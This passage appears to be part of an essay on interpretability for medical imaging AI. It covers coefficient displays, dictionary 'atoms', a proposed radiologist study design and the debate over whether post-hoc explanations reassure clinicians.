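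People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at predicting its estimates. But they didn't follow those estimates more closely, and people who saw coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes. The paper suggests that the extra information overloaded them. Someone multiplying floor area by its coefficient may not notice that a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms is an unusual case for the model.

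The features in this experiment were about as easy to understand as features can be. Floor area has a name and a unit, and a buyer can measure it without the model. If the coefficient is 8,000 dollars per square metre, ten more square metres add 80,000 dollars to the predicted price, and the buyer has some idea whether that is reasonable. She can also picture two flats that differ only in area.

An atom has none of these advantages. A doctor who reads that atom 7 has a coefficient of 0.052 can't look at an X-ray and tell whether it contains 3 units of the atom or 30. The unit depends on how training happened to scale the atom, and the sign can depend on which of several equally good dictionaries training produced. She also can't easily picture two patients who differ in only one atom, because the atoms overlap. With 25 atoms, she would have to add 25 products to predict the score.

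Clinicians shown a table of coefficients may therefore face the drawbacks of extra information seen in the experiment without gaining its main benefit, the ability to predict the model's output. This is an extrapolation, because the participants were not specialists, and a radiologist might notice an unusual X-ray more readily than a layperson notices an unusual flat. A better display would show the two or three atoms that most move the patient's score away from the average, with their contributions already calculated. It should also warn the doctor when the atoms rebuild the X-ray poorly, since the model then leaves out much of what the image shows.

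### How to test atoms on clinicians

There seems to be no published study in which clinicians named, rated or used the atoms of a medical image model. In the closest work, Abdulaal and colleagues had a radiologist edit reports written from the names of atoms, but the radiologist didn't judge the atoms. Wesp and colleagues had a language model name their atoms. *RadPRISM* (2026) scores each of 17 learned chest X-ray concepts, including chest drains and pneumothorax, but these concepts come from a fixed scheme applied to radiology reports, so nobody had to work out what they were.

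A study could start by replacing the language model with radiologists. Wesp and colleagues took the 20 images with the largest amounts of each atom and chose the five that differed most. Twenty radiologists could look at such sets for 40 atoms of a chest X-ray network and write down what the images in each set have in common, without seeing the coefficients or each other's answers. The researchers should mix in sets from random atoms and sets of randomly picked X-rays as a baseline for agreement. Gandomkar and colleagues' experiment is a useful model for this stage, and its five agreements in 41 suggest that researchers shouldn't expect many.

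A second group of radiologists would then test the names. Given only an atom's name and two X-rays, they would say which X-ray contains more of the atom, so guessing would be right half the time. Both X-rays should come from patients with the same diagnosis. Otherwise, an atom for chest drains that was misnamed "pneumothorax" could pass the test.

The researchers could test whether clinicians can predict changes in the model's score by showing them an atom, its coefficient and an X-ray, then asking whether the score would rise or fall after a specific edit, such as removing a drain. Checking their answers against the model's actual response would also expose atoms with convincing names that don't match their effects.

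The last stage would test diagnosis. The researchers would randomly assign clinicians to work with no AI, the score alone, the score and a heat map, or the score and its main atoms. A fifth group would see atoms from another patient's explanation. If this group did as well as the one with the real atoms, the benefit would come from having an explanation on the screen and not from its content. Some of the wrong scores should come from a planted shortcut that has its own atom, so that clinicians have a fair chance of noticing the error from the explanation. The analysis should separately count how often clinicians accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice, because an explanation that only made them more suspicious would reduce the first count and increase the second.

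Such a study would have to be large. Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 clinicians three biased cases each, and their estimate of how much heat maps helped against biased models had a margin of error of about five points. A similar comparison of two groups would need roughly 900 clinicians, or more cases per clinician, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points.

### False reassurance, and a use for developers

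Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods can't reassure a doctor about a decision for an individual patient. A heat map shows where the evidence lies, but the doctor has to supply the reason that area matters, and she will tend to assume that the model saw what she would have looked for. The paper recommends that hospitals instead rely on thorough testing of the model, including on patients from elsewhere.

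Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, reply that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a model's reasoning. Doctors rely on explanations from colleagues, which often don't match how those colleagues reached their judgments. The paper cites a study by Senoner and colleagues, in which radiologists given explanations were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. It also cites an experiment by Wang and Yin (2021) in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change.

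The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Senoner and colleagues found a gain averaged over many X-rays, which is a good reason to use their heat maps for that task. But a doctor who sees a convincing map still doesn't know whether the model is wrong about this patient. In the experiments with biased models and with text, explanations did little to help people spot errors or made errors harder to spot. Hatherley and colleagues themselves suggest combining explanations with information about how the developers built the system and how reliable it is.

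Another reply to Ghassemi and colleagues is that explanations can help developers find faults even if they can't show that a single diagnosis is correct. A developer can look through hundreds of heat maps for a recurring oddity, then edit the images to check whether the model depends on it. If the suspicion is wrong, she has lost only some time. Wollek and colleagues noticed in this way that both kinds of map sometimes marked a chest tube instead of the pneumothorax. The developer still has to recognise the oddity, which Adebayo and colleagues' participants often failed to do when nobody had told them what to look for. The radiologists in the pneumothorax study said afterwards that the maps had helped them see how much the network relied on chest tubes, but by then they had looked at 160 X-rays.
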